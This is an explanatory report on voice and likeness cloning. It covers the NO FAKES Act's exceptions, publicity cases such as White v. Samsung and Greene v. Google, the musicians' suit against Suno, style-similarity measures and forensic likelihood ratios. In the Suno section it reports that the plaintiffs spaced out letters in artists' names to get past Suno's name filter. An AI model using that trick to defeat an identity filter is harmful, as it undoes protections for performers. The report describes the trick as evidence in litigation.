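- News, public affairs and sports coverage may use a replica that is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it.
- Documentaries and historical or biographical works may portray the person as themselves, with some fictionalisation, unless the replica creates a false impression that the person really took part. There is a further restriction on replicas in music that accompanies a film.
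- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody may use a replica if they are "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest.
- Anyone may make a use that is fleeting or negligible.
- Advertisements for any of these works may include the replica if it is relevant to the work.

None of them applies to sexually explicit replicas.

Of the conditions in this list, "bona fide" depends on the speaker's sincerity, "materially relevant" on the rest of the programme, and "false impression" on what the audience believes. A disclaimer is not a defence under the bill, but a documentary is less likely to give a false impression that the person took part if a caption tells viewers that software generated the narrator's voice.

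Tennessee lists similar uses but excuses them only to the extent that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects them. This leaves judges to decide the hard cases, much as the Copyright Office recommended. Denmark's bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless the content is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe told B.T. that courts would have to decide what counts as satire, which would be difficult. Someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it invasive even if it ended with a satire label or came from a satire page.

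### One sentence in a parody and an advertisement

Suppose someone clones Nora's voice and generates a six-second clip of it saying, "I'll read anything if you pay me by the hour." Nora has licensed nothing. The same file then appears in four places, and everyone who publishes it knows she did not authorise it.

| Where the clip appears | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|
| A comedy podcast's sketch about Nora narrating a terrible forty-volume fantasy series | Permitted as parody |
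| A trailer for that episode | Permitted, because the clip is relevant to the episode |
| An audiobook service's advertisement | Violation |
| A post that presents the clip as a leaked recording of Nora | Violation |

The audio is equally realistic and close to Nora's voice in all four places, and she gave permission for none of them. Only the use differs, so a filter that examines only the file must either block all four or release all four. Blocking the clip would be wrong for the podcast and its trailer, and releasing it would be wrong for the advertisement and the post. A more accurate encoder or a different threshold would not help, because the four files are identical.

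Even knowing that a use is an advertisement is not enough to determine whether it is permitted, because the trailer is an advertisement too. The company could ask customers to declare how they plan to use a clip, but it would be relying on their honesty, and a clip made for the sketch can end up at the audiobook service a week later.

The exceptions protect speakers from liability, but they do not require a company to generate the parody for them, and the First Amendment restricts governments, not private firms. If Nora's company adopted the imitation constraint voluntarily, it could therefore refuse all four clips without classifying their uses. That would make the rule much easier to check, but the podcast would have to hire an impressionist or use another service.

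### The free-speech objections

Congress cannot dismiss the podcast's interests so easily, and there was some disagreement about the bill even though the committee approved it unanimously. Three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns before the vote, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, commented on the obligations the bill places on platforms.

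Civil-liberties groups went further in their criticism. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. EFF signed a letter urging the committee not to advance the bill as written. In EFF's *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) calls it another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms.

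FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, objected that an earlier version turned a narrow protection into a broad property right. It argued that the law can already punish AI-generated fraud and defamation, while a property right makes expression depend on permission. The 2026 version still defines the right as a property right, so this objection still applies. But fraud and defamation law would not help Nora much against an honest advertisement that used her cloned voice and openly labelled it as synthetic, although state publicity laws might.

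The NO FAKES Act already exempts parody, satire and news. The White House asked for such exceptions in its legislative framework for AI. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the American recording industry's trade association (RIAA), quotes that framework in support of the bill. Much of the remaining dispute is about who applies the exceptions and how quickly.

A platform is the first to apply the bill's exceptions, after someone sends it a notice. If it removes the clip promptly and meets the bill's other conditions, it is not liable. If it keeps the clip up and a court later finds a violation, even a platform that tried in good faith to comply owes at least $25,000 for that work, plus the winner's legal fees. If a platform is 95% sure that the podcast's sketch is lawful, and Nora is certain to sue, keeping the sketch up has an expected cost of 0.05 × $25,000, or $1,250,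 before legal fees. That is probably more than the sketch earns. The bill limits a platform to paying actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed that the material was a replica and also a parody.

The podcast's producers can object to the removal by sending a counter-notice with a notarised signature and a statement under penalty of perjury. The platform may then restore the sketch, but only after at least 14 days, when a joke about the previous night's election debate would be out of date. Platforms that mainly host users' uploads must also take down later copies that match a digital fingerprint of the reported clip. A notice about the audiobook advertisement could therefore affect the parody if someone uploads the same six-second file by itself.

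The sponsors have a partial answer. *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2026) points to the counter-notice process and to exemptions for libraries and research. The committee's text also requires anyone who sends a notice to state a good-faith belief that the exclusions for parody, news and other uses do not apply. A knowing misrepresentation, which includes failing to consider those exclusions in good faith, costs at least $25,000. This should deter careless or abusive notices, but it does little about a sincere mistake by Nora, who may see no parody in a sketch that mocks her. The podcast faces the same penalty for a bad counter-notice, which may discourage small creators from sending one even when they are right.

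These safeguards apply to speech that is already published. If Nora's company refuses to generate the clip, the podcast has no removal to contest and no statutory right to a counter-notice. The company would have to create its own appeal process if it wanted to exempt parody.

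## Where imitating a style becomes imitating a person

If Nora's company refuses to clone her voice, the podcast can still ask for a dry, unhurried narrator who sounds slightly hoarse. That request describes a style, a set of features that many people can share, whereas an identity belongs to one person.

Styles and identities consist of the same kinds of features, and each extra detail leaves fewer people who fit. Suppose a casting directory lists 5,000 narrators. Of these, 900 are women with low voices, 60 of those are also hoarse, and seven of the 60 are Irish. Only one of the seven, Nora, also played the villain in a game called *Salt Harbour*. The hard cases are combinations of ordinary features that only one person has.

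### The robot on the game show set

Samsung ran a series of magazine advertisements with joke predictions. One showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show where Vanna White turned over letters. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." According to the Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), the advertising agency chose the costume to resemble White and referred to the result as the "Vanna White" ad. It paid the other celebrities in the campaign, but White had not consented and received nothing.

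She sued, and the judge ruled against her without a trial. Her claim under California's publicity statute failed again on appeal. Ristanovic explains in *Vanna White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* that the court took its definition of "likeness" from *Midler*, where the word meant a visual image, and that a robot with mechanical features did not reproduce her image.

The common law gave White a better claim. Judge Goodwin's majority opinion noted that many women wear long gowns and large jewellery, and some may turn over letters while playing Scrabble, but only White dressed like that and turned letters on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*. A jury could therefore find that Samsung had used her identity without using her name, face or voice. The court refused to list the ways of taking an identity because any list would invite "the clever advertising strategist" to find one that wasn't on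 it (quoted in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's memo *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age*, 2023).

Judge Alarcon dissented in part. He thought the gown, wig and jewellery were common to many performers, and that the one unusual feature, the set, belonged to the show and not to White.

Samsung asked the court to reconsider, and the Ninth Circuit panel refused. Alarcon wanted the full court to rehear the case, but it declined in March 1993, over a dissent by Judge Kozinski (*White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, 1993). Kozinski argued that the decision "withdraws far more from the public domain than prudence and common sense allow". He thought the majority had made it unlawful for an advertiser to remind people of a celebrity, and had given White a right over what she did for a living. He also thought the decision conflicted with the First Amendment and with federal copyright law, which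 leaves ideas free for others to build on.

The dissenters seem to have had a point about the set. A robot in a gown and wig would remind few people of White if it stood beside a refrigerator, but a robot in overalls turning letters on the *Wheel of Fortune* set would probably still remind people of her.

Nora has the same problem with *Salt Harbour*. If the studio hires a different actor for the sequel, gives her the same lines and tells her to keep the villain's drawl, players will think of Nora. A ban on anything that evokes Nora would therefore stop the studio from recasting its own character. Banning only imitations of Nora's voice would allow the new actor, but it would also have allowed Samsung's robot.

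### What Suno returns for a musician's name

Suno sells software that generates songs from written prompts. On 31 August 2026, the songwriter Jason Isbell, the singer David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued the company in a federal court in Massachusetts, on behalf of musicians generally. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Isbell, Lowery and colleagues, 2026) alleges that typing only a musician's name produces a song, a written description and a picture that evoke that musician. The claims rely on state publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric data, and none depends on Suno having reproduced a recording.

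The musicians tried many names, and put spaces between the letters in some of them to get past Suno's filter. The first two columns below come from their complaint. The last column is a rough judgement of how many other musicians would fit the result.

| Prompt | What Suno allegedly returned | Who else would fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Carly Simon's name | "1970s soft rock singer-songwriter" | Dozens of singers |
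| "Ed Calle" | Latin jazz, one version with "ad-lib sax stabs", and a picture of a saxophone and palm trees | Many saxophonists |
| "buddy guy" | Slow electric Chicago blues, in a voice said to evoke Guy's timbre and phrasing | Many, unless the voice is as close as alleged |
| "t o m w a i t s" | Blues rock in a voice said to evoke Waits's half-growl | A few |
| "m i c h a e l j a c k s o n" | "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a white glove in the picture and the lyrics | Nobody |

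In Isbell's case, Suno produced a song called "Paper Bell", according to ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026).

Some of the examples depend on a combination of features, as White's case did. For Snoop Dogg, Suno returned West Coast funk-rap, a smooth vocal delivery, a palm tree, a fancy car and the title "Blue Bandana". The musicians concede that a blue bandana alone evokes nobody, but argue that the features together evoke Snoop Dogg.

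They also show how a song generated from an artist's name could end up in an advertisement. Suno's paying users can save a voice from one song and use it in another. The musicians prompted Suno with "The Chicks", a country trio, saved the resulting voice, and had it sing "Have you driven a Ford lately". In 1985, Ford's agency had to find and rehearse a singer, Ula Hedwig, to get something similar.

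Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* quotes the plaintiffs' statement that they claim no genre, style or musical idea and would not stop anyone, "human or machine", from making blues. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about the composer Maria Schneider. When they entered the name of her orchestra, Suno returned spacious orchestral jazz with lush harmonies. They argue that a composer's recognisable musical persona identifies her as surely as a voice does. But the persona people hear on a composer's record is mostly style. If a court accepted this argument, other composers would need to know how much lush orchestral jazz they could write before it counted as using her persona.

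### Suno's defence and the amended complaint

On 3 November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that Suno's lawyers compared a prompt to a producer in a studio asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argued that the First Amendment protects the use of names as shorthand for genres. They also argued that names never reach the music model, because Suno first translates them into tags, such as "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock" for "Duran Duran". According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), Suno also argued that a prompt is the user's act and that the training data has no field for artists' names.

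Translating names into tags is a good defence only if the tags are vague. Hundreds of bands fit "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock", so a song made from those tags alone owes little to Duran Duran. But when the musicians entered the name of Lowery's band Camper Van Beethoven, Suno described the song as quirky late-1980s alternative rock with folk-rock and occasional accordion and fiddle, which fits few bands. If Suno's hidden tags were as detailed as its published descriptions, they could preserve most of what identifies a band while removing its name.

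The translation also seems to have missed some names. When the musicians entered "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", the legal name of the rapper Common, the song repeated the full name in its chorus and added "Three names, one man". Perhaps the filter covered only his stage name. The chorus proves that the name reached whatever wrote the lyrics, but not that the singer's voice resembled Common's.

Finally, Suno argues that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, so musicians cannot use state publicity laws to get around that choice. Klein quotes its warning about "a shadow state law IP regime". According to Quinn Emanuel, a California federal court rejected a similar argument in 2023 in a case about Reface, an app that swaps users' faces with those of well-known people. The court reasoned that the plaintiff, a reality television star, was objecting to the use of his likeness, not disputing who owned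 the pictures. That reasoning is much more helpful to a singer whose voice Suno reproduces than to one whose genre it reproduces.

Illustrators tried a broader version of the theory in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit against companies that make image generators. The companies replied that style is not identity and that users, not the companies, typed the artists' names. Quinn Emanuel expected the artists to struggle with their publicity claims without evidence that the companies had used their names to promote the products. The musicians have tried to address this problem by alleging that Suno encourages paid marketing partners to advertise what it can do with an artist's name.

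On 24 November the plaintiffs replaced their complaint. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the new version has 20 named plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. The additions answer Suno's objections that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, or on behalf of dead artists.

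The new complaint also covers v6, a model that Suno released in September and says it trained from scratch on licensed music. The plaintiffs reply that a record label can license a recording without licensing the performer's identity. They allege that "Franz Nicolay", the name of one of the new plaintiffs, still produces accordion-led folk-punk, and that "Willie Colón" produces salsa with trombones and puts his name, accent included, in the lyrics. A Suno spokesperson told reporters that current models turn artists' names into general musical descriptions.

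Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion on 25 November "in light of the amended complaint". According to the Tokyo Ticker, the motion challenged a complaint that had since been replaced, so the denial decided nothing about whether Suno had done anything wrong, and Suno can make its arguments again. This reading is more convincing than Houghton's, which treats the denial as a sign that prompting with names is becoming a major legal liability.

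A separate case may test the easier question of voice. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that Presley's estate and the owners of his music rights sued Suno in California on 6 November over both copyright and his name, image and likeness. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026) describes the claim that Suno's songs reproduce Presley's voice in breach of Tennessee law. A court could accept that claim without deciding whether anyone has rights in a style such as rockabilly.

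### Testing whether a name adds anything

If someone enters a musician's name and the software produces a song in her genre, that doesn't show whether it imitated her or merely chose the right genre. The complaint contrasts two Chicago rappers, Common and Chief Keef, whose names produced very different music, but two suitable genre tags would have produced the same contrast. Common is known for reflective, jazz-influenced hip-hop, and Chief Keef for drill, a bleaker and more minimal kind of rap.

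An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could generate 100 songs from "Buddy Guy", 100 from the tags that Suno substitutes for his name, and 100 from an invented name. People who know Guy's records would hear all 300 in random order and name any singer they recognised. If most listeners named Guy for 40 of the songs made from his name and 38 of those made from the tags, the name would have added almost nothing. If the figures were 40 and 5, the software would be using something about Guy that the tags leave out. Alper and colleagues used invented names for a similar purpose in their study of faces.

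### Measuring visual style

Software can compare pictures by style as well as by face. One long-used measure starts with a neural network trained to recognise objects. Such a network contains many filters, each of which responds to a particular visual feature, such as short brushstrokes or patches of yellow, at every position in a picture. The measure records how often each pair of features occurs together and ignores where:

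G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) F(j, k)

F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k. The values of G for every pair of filters form a grid called a Gram matrix. To compare two pictures, the software subtracts one picture's grid from the other's, squares the differences and adds them up. A small total means the pictures have similar styles.

Take a network with two filters and three pictures with four positions each.

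| Picture | Short strokes | Yellow | G for strokes with yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

A and B have different layouts but identical Gram matrices, because the short strokes are yellow in both. C contains the same amount of each feature, but the two features never occur in the same place. Its distance from A is 2² + 2² = 8, since the matrix lists each pair twice. The method doesn't completely separate style from subject, because two artists who both paint wheat fields will share some textures whatever their styles.

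A picture can closely resemble an artist's work without pointing to that artist in particular, because it may resemble other artists' work just as closely. Suppose an illustrator named Ilse asks an image company never to imitate her, and the company scores each generated picture's similarity to different illustrators' work from 0 to 1. One picture scores 0.82 against Ilse's work and 0.80 against another illustrator's. A second scores 0.71 against Ilse's and no higher than 0.45 against anyone else's. If the company blocks pictures that score above 0.75 against Ilse's work, it will block the first and release the second, although the second points to Ilse much more clearly.

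The company could instead measure how far Ilse is ahead of the next closest artist:

m(x, p) = s(x, p) − max s(x, q), over all other artists q

The margin m is 0.02 for the first picture and 0.26 for the second. It distinguishes style from identity better than the raw score does, but it depends on which artists the company includes. If the company leaves out the other illustrator who works like Ilse, the first picture will also seem to imitate Ilse. And if a picture deliberately copies an artist with many followers, the margin will still be small because the picture also resembles her followers' work.

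### Measuring written style

For text, researchers often count very common words, such as "the", "of" and "but", because writers use them at fairly steady rates whatever the topic. Burrows's Delta, a measure named after the literary scholar John Burrows, turns those counts into a distance between two texts:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here n is the number of different words counted, and zᵢ is how many standard deviations a text's rate for word i is above or below the average for a collection of texts. Suppose a disputed essay has values of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 for three words, and a novelist's known work has 0.8, −0.7 and 0.4. Each pair differs by 0.2, so Delta is 0.2. Another writer's values are −0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, which differ from the essay's by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so Delta is 1.0 and the essay is much closer to the novelist's work. A real comparison compares the rates of hundreds of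 words and needs long samples, because the counts in a short text vary too much by chance.

Authorship verification tests whether a particular person wrote a text. One method, the impostors method, compares the disputed text with the candidate's work and with work by a set of other writers, the impostors. In each of many rounds, it picks a random half of the words and checks whether the candidate's work is closer to the disputed text than every impostor's. If the candidate's work is closest in 87 of 100 rounds, her score is 0.87. A candidate with a common style will lose many rounds to impostors who write much as she does.

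Gupta and Ishihara use a fixed threshold and don't compare the text with other authors' writing, so they could count it as a successful imitation of one Amazon reviewer even if it was just as close to fifty others. Adding other authors as impostors would catch that error but would not solve the problem of copied phrases, because copied sentences also contain the author's common words.

Another problem is that a verifier trained to catch forgeries should conclude that the novelist didn't write a skilful pastiche, but a company enforcing a ban wants to flag it because it sounds like her. The features that best distinguish a forgery from her own writing may be ones that no reader notices, so the company would need to check that the verifier's score agrees with readers' judgements.

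### Three kinds of request

A rule has to distinguish imitating Nora's style from speaking as Nora, and cover descriptions that identify her without naming her.

| Request | Example | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| In the style of X | "Read this the way Nora would, dry and slow" | Features that other narrators share |
| As X | "Make Nora read this" | A performance that passes as hers |
| A description that fits only X | "Use the voice of the villain in *Salt Harbour*" | Her voice, without her name |

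For a request "in the style of Nora", the company could replace her name with tags such as "dry" and "slow", and generate the audio in a voice unlike hers. To check that the tags are vague enough, it could count how many narrators in its directory fit them. Sixty matches would probably be enough, but a single match would mean the tags still identify her. Reuters' *Music labels' AI lawsuits create new copyright puzzle for US courts* (2024) describes how a reporter asked the music generator Udio for an Americana song in the style of the singer Tift Merritt and got a ballad about driving old backroads. Merritt called it an "imitation" that "doesn't make the cut for any album of mine". Backroads are a common subject in Americana, so the lyrics alone wouldn't identify her. A rule that bans only identifiable imitation would allow them, though Merritt might still object.

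A request for output "as Nora" names the person to imitate, so the company can refuse it without measuring anything. It should refuse even if its model would imitate her badly. Otherwise a customer could publish a poor imitation under her name, much as Grammarly put Julia Angwin's name to a clumsy sentence.

Descriptions that fit only Nora are harder to catch because they don't contain her name for a filter to find. The Tokyo Ticker cites an explainer in which the Japan Actors' Union notes that a character's name alone can point to a particular voice actor. The company could add Nora's roles to her entry in its register, along with her stage names and common misspellings. It could not list every indirect description, such as "the woman who read the audiobook my sister gave me, the one about the lighthouse", which identifies Nora only to someone who knows which audiobook that was.

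Some prompts imitate a particular person without naming anyone. The musicians suing Suno typed "smooth criminal", which is a Michael Jackson song title but also an ordinary description of a charming thief. Suno returned songs called "Back Alley Glide" and, on another attempt, a picture of a man walking in a white suit like the one Jackson wore in the video. A user who only wanted a song about a thief would have got an imitation of Jackson by accident. Blocking the phrase would penalise that user, so the company would have to check the output for resemblance to Jackson instead.

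## Forensic voice comparison and what its scores mean

When Nora's company checks an output for resemblance to her, it gets a number that somebody has to interpret. Forensic scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1940s, because police and courts want to know whether two recordings come from the same speaker. For some years, some American courts accepted the "voiceprint", which treats a voice like a fingerprint. Speech scientists rejected it, and many forensic examiners now calculate how strongly a resemblance supports one explanation over another.

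### Why forensic scientists rejected the voiceprint

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of the voiceprint to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where engineers invented the sound spectrograph, a machine that draws a picture of speech energy over time and frequency. During the Second World War, Bell researchers investigated whether these pictures could identify speakers on enemy radio. Two of them, C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp, completed a report in 1944 that stayed classified until 1960. They warned that microphones, emotion, disguise and ordinary variation all change how a speaker's spectrogram looks. They also suggested collecting data on how common each vocal feature was, since a similarity that many speakers share is weak evidence. They gave no error rates.

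Lawrence Kersta, who had also worked at Bell, promoted a much simpler method in 1962. An examiner compared spectrograms of the same ten common words and judged by eye whether they matched. Kersta reported 99.65% correct identifications, but his experiments were closed-set, meaning the right speaker was always one of the candidates and the examiner only had to pick the closest match. In a police case, the right speaker may not be among the candidates.

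Researchers at Michigan State University ran a harder test, with 29 trained examiners and 34,996 comparisons. Under conditions meant to resemble casework, examiners who had to give an answer wrongly matched different speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly separated recordings of the same speaker about 13% of the time. The researchers estimated that letting examiners decline difficult cases would cut these error rates to about 2% and 5% but leave a quarter of comparisons undecided.

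In *People v. King* (1968), Kersta told a California court that his method was about as accurate as fingerprinting. Seven scientific and technical witnesses opposed him, including the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, who likened Kersta's tests with voice mimics to parlour tricks. Kersta admitted that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective, and the appeal court rejected the evidence. Other courts were more receptive, including Maine's highest court in 1978. In 1979 the US National Research Council reviewed the method and urged great caution, finding that neither theory nor representative data adequately supported its assumptions about how much one speaker's voice varies and how much different speakers' voices overlap.

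A person's voice changes with mood, tiredness, illness, audience and age. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels shifted substantially between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of around 1970, and Nora changes her voice on purpose whenever she plays a villain. Different people can also sound much alike. Two recordings of Nora may therefore differ more from each other than one of them does from a recording of somebody else.

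The term "voiceprint" is still used, although the original method is not. US federal law gives a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data, and some engineers describe speaker embeddings as unique vocal signatures. Yang and colleagues object that an embedding depends on the recording as well as the speaker. In one set of experiments, embeddings that worked well for recognising speakers also carried information about the words spoken, the recording channel and the length of the clip. A recent system had an equal error rate of only 0.39% on a standard benchmark, but this figure, like Kersta's 99.65%, applies only to recordings similar to those tested.

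### Two hypotheses and a ratio

The method that Yang and colleagues recommend in place of the voiceprint starts with two competing hypotheses. Usually one is that the known person made the questioned recording, and the other is that somebody else from a relevant population did. The relevant population is the group of other speakers against whom a resemblance is judged common or rare. The examiner then calculates a likelihood ratio:

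LR = p(E | H₁) / p(E | H₂)

E is the evidence, such as a similarity score. The numerator is the probability of that evidence if the known person spoke, and the denominator is its probability if someone else in the population did. A ratio above 1 supports H₁, a ratio below 1 supports H₂, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

Suppose an anonymous woman phones a radio station and insults a publisher, who suspects Nora. Software compares the call with recordings of Nora and returns a similarity score of 0.70. Because scores vary continuously, the examiner uses probability densities, which measure how concentrated scores are near a given value. The density at 0.70 is 0.4 for pairs of recordings of the same woman and 0.01 for pairs of recordings of different women from the general population, a ratio of 40.

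But perhaps the caller sounds like a trained presenter. Presenters learn to speak in similar ways, so different presenters score 0.70 against each other much more often. If the density at that score is 0.2 among presenters, the ratio falls to 2, even though the call and Nora's recordings are the same.

A ratio of 40 doesn't mean that the odds are 40 to 1 that Nora made the call. To get those odds, someone has to multiply the ratio by the prior odds, the odds before anyone compared the voices:

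posterior odds = LR × prior odds

If Nora and 1,000 other women could equally well have made the call, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000.

| Who else might have called | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability that Nora called |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women from the general population | 0.4 / 0.01 = 40 | 40 to 1,000 | About 4% |
| 1,000 trained presenters | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 | 2 to 1,000 | About 0.2% |

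The choice of population affects the prior odds too. Suppose only 50 of the original 1,000 women are presenters, and the station is certain that a presenter called. The prior odds are then 1 to 50, and a ratio of 2 gives posterior odds of 2 to 50, or a probability of about 4% again. It would be a mistake to combine the ratio of 40 from the general population with prior odds of 1 to 50, because that would count the caller's trained delivery twice and give a probability of about 44%.

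Examiners usually report only the likelihood ratio, because the prior odds depend on other evidence, such as where Nora was that evening. When the data are too limited to justify a number, an examiner can describe the strength of the evidence in words but should still explain the reasoning and the uncertainty.

### Why an unusual voice is stronger evidence

The phone call example used one curve for all pairs of different speakers, so it ignored how unusual each voice was. A resemblance to an unusual voice is stronger evidence than an equally close resemblance to an ordinary one, but a similarity score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

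In *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, Morrison (2015) demonstrated the problem using simulated data, for which he could calculate the true ratios. He simulated 1,000 sources, which could stand for speakers, each with its own average on a single measurement. These averages were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and repeated measurements of one source varied around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

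If a suspect's average is 2, which is higher than most, Morrison's distributions give a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for a questioned recording that measures 3 and about 1.5 for one that measures 1. Both recordings are one unit from the suspect's average, so they are equally similar to the suspect. But a measurement of 3 is rarer in the population, so it is less likely to have come from someone else. A method based only on the size of the difference would give both recordings the same ratio.

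Morrison found that methods based only on similarity or difference performed poorly. Scores that also accounted for how typical the recording was came reasonably close to the true ratios if he converted them suitably. The cosine score that Nora's company uses measures only similarity. If Nora has an unusually low, hoarse voice and another protected person has a very ordinary one, a score of 0.70 is stronger evidence for Nora than for the other person, but the company's software will treat the two scores alike.

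### Calibration and validation

Calibration turns raw scores into ratios that mean what they claim to. The examiner collects many pairs of recordings, some by the same speaker and some by different speakers, and fits a formula to their scores. One common choice, logistic regression, makes the logarithm of the ratio a straight line:

log₁₀ LR = a + b × s

Suppose the fit gives a = −5.4 and b = 10. A score of 0.70 gives a ratio of about 40, and a score of 0.54 gives a ratio of 1. A score of 0.40 gives about 0.04, which means the evidence is 25 times more probable if the speakers are different. So with this software, even a clearly positive score can be evidence that two recordings come from different people.

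The calibration holds only for recordings like those used to fit it. A phone line removes part of the sound, so a call may score lower against Nora's studio recordings than those recordings score against each other. An examiner who calibrated on studio pairs could then mistake the effect of the phone line for a difference between speakers. Yang and colleagues therefore want examiners to validate the method on recordings that match the case in channel, language, length, speaking style and quality. Here, each test pair would combine a phone call with a studio recording.

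Researchers often summarise a validation test with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It penalises a method for ratios that point the wrong way, and the penalty grows with the strength of the mistaken claim:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

A perfect method would have a cost of 0, while one that always returned an uninformative ratio of 1 would have a cost of 1.

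Suppose a test has two same-speaker pairs, with ratios of 40 and 2, and two different-speaker pairs, with ratios of 0.1 and 0.5. All four ratios favor the correct answer, and Cllr is 0.34. If the last pair instead gets a ratio of 40, that one strong mistake raises Cllr to 1.53, which is worse than the 1 a method would get by giving every pair a ratio of 1. A real validation uses the same calculation but needs many more pairs. Cllr also rises when ratios are poorly calibrated. A method can rank every pair correctly and still have a high Cllr because all its ratios are 1,000 times too large.

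### *Greene v. Google*

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, the morning news programme of the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In autumn 2024 a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice*. The colleague had heard NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into a podcast-style conversation between two synthetic hosts. Greene listened and thought the male host sounded just like him, down to the "uhhs" and "likes" that he had tried for years to stop saying.

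Boies Schiller Flexner's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Greene in a California state court on 23 January, accuses Google of using recordings of his voice to train the product and of deliberately imitating him. It brings claims under California's publicity statute and common law, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. It also alleges that Google, whatever technical means it used, made the host sound so much like Greene that ordinary listeners reasonably believed they were hearing him.

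Google called the allegations baseless. Its spokesperson told The Washington Post that the male voice was "based on a paid professional actor Google hired".

In March, Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's claims were really about the copying of his recordings and so were displaced by federal copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court on 23 July. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), he reasoned that Greene's claims concern the voice NotebookLM produces, not the recordings that may have been used to produce it. Google had also tried to distinguish *Midler*, in which a human singer did the imitating, but Breyer wrote that Greene's claims were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". He did not consider Google's separate request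 to dismiss the case.

Google then filed a demurrer in state court, arguing that the facts alleged would not amount to a valid claim even if they were true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October that a California judge had overruled the demurrer, so the case can go ahead. No court has yet decided whether the voice is Greene's or sounds enough like his.

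### What a score of 53–60% means

Greene's main technical evidence comes from an unnamed company that sells voice-recognition software. The company compared the NotebookLM host with recordings of *Morning Edition* and *Left, Right & Center*, a political podcast that Greene also hosts. Paragraph 59 of the complaint reports a "confidence rating of 53-60%", on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google trained the NotebookLM software on his voice.

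The Inquirer reports that a score above zero means the voices are similar and a score below zero means they are probably different. The scale extends to −100%, and probabilities can't be negative, so a score of 53–60% isn't the probability that Greene's claim is true. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 100% would turn 53–60% into about 77–80%, but that wouldn't be a probability either, because nobody has shown that 77% of synthetic voices with this score come from the person they resemble.

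The rating isn't a likelihood ratio either, because it measures how well the evidence fits only one hypothesis, and a likelihood ratio compares that with how well the same evidence fits another. The company considers any score above 50% on its scale "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker, but we can't tell from that label how often synthetic voices based on somebody else would score above 50% against Greene.

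What the rating measures is also unclear. Boies Schiller Flexner present it as confidence about training, but the company's label concerns whether two samples share a speaker. A similarity score is poor evidence about training because a speech model can copy the voices of people it has never trained on, as Kim and colleagues showed. Google could also have trained on thousands of hours of radio that included Greene without giving its host his voice.

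The company did take one step towards a likelihood ratio by comparing the synthetic host with other NPR hosts. It found little or no similarity, which is evidence that its software doesn't simply give high scores to anyone with a public-radio delivery. But other NPR hosts are too narrow a comparison group. Google says it hired an actor, so the relevant population should include the men Google might plausibly have hired to sound like a relaxed podcast host.

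The number of comparisons also matters. Suppose 1 in 100 American men who present or narrate for a living would score at least 53% against this synthetic voice by coincidence. If the company had tested ten of them, there would have been a 90% chance that none scored that high. Yet in a profession of 20,000 men, about 200 would score as high as Greene. To be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100, the company would have to test about 300 men and find no high scores.

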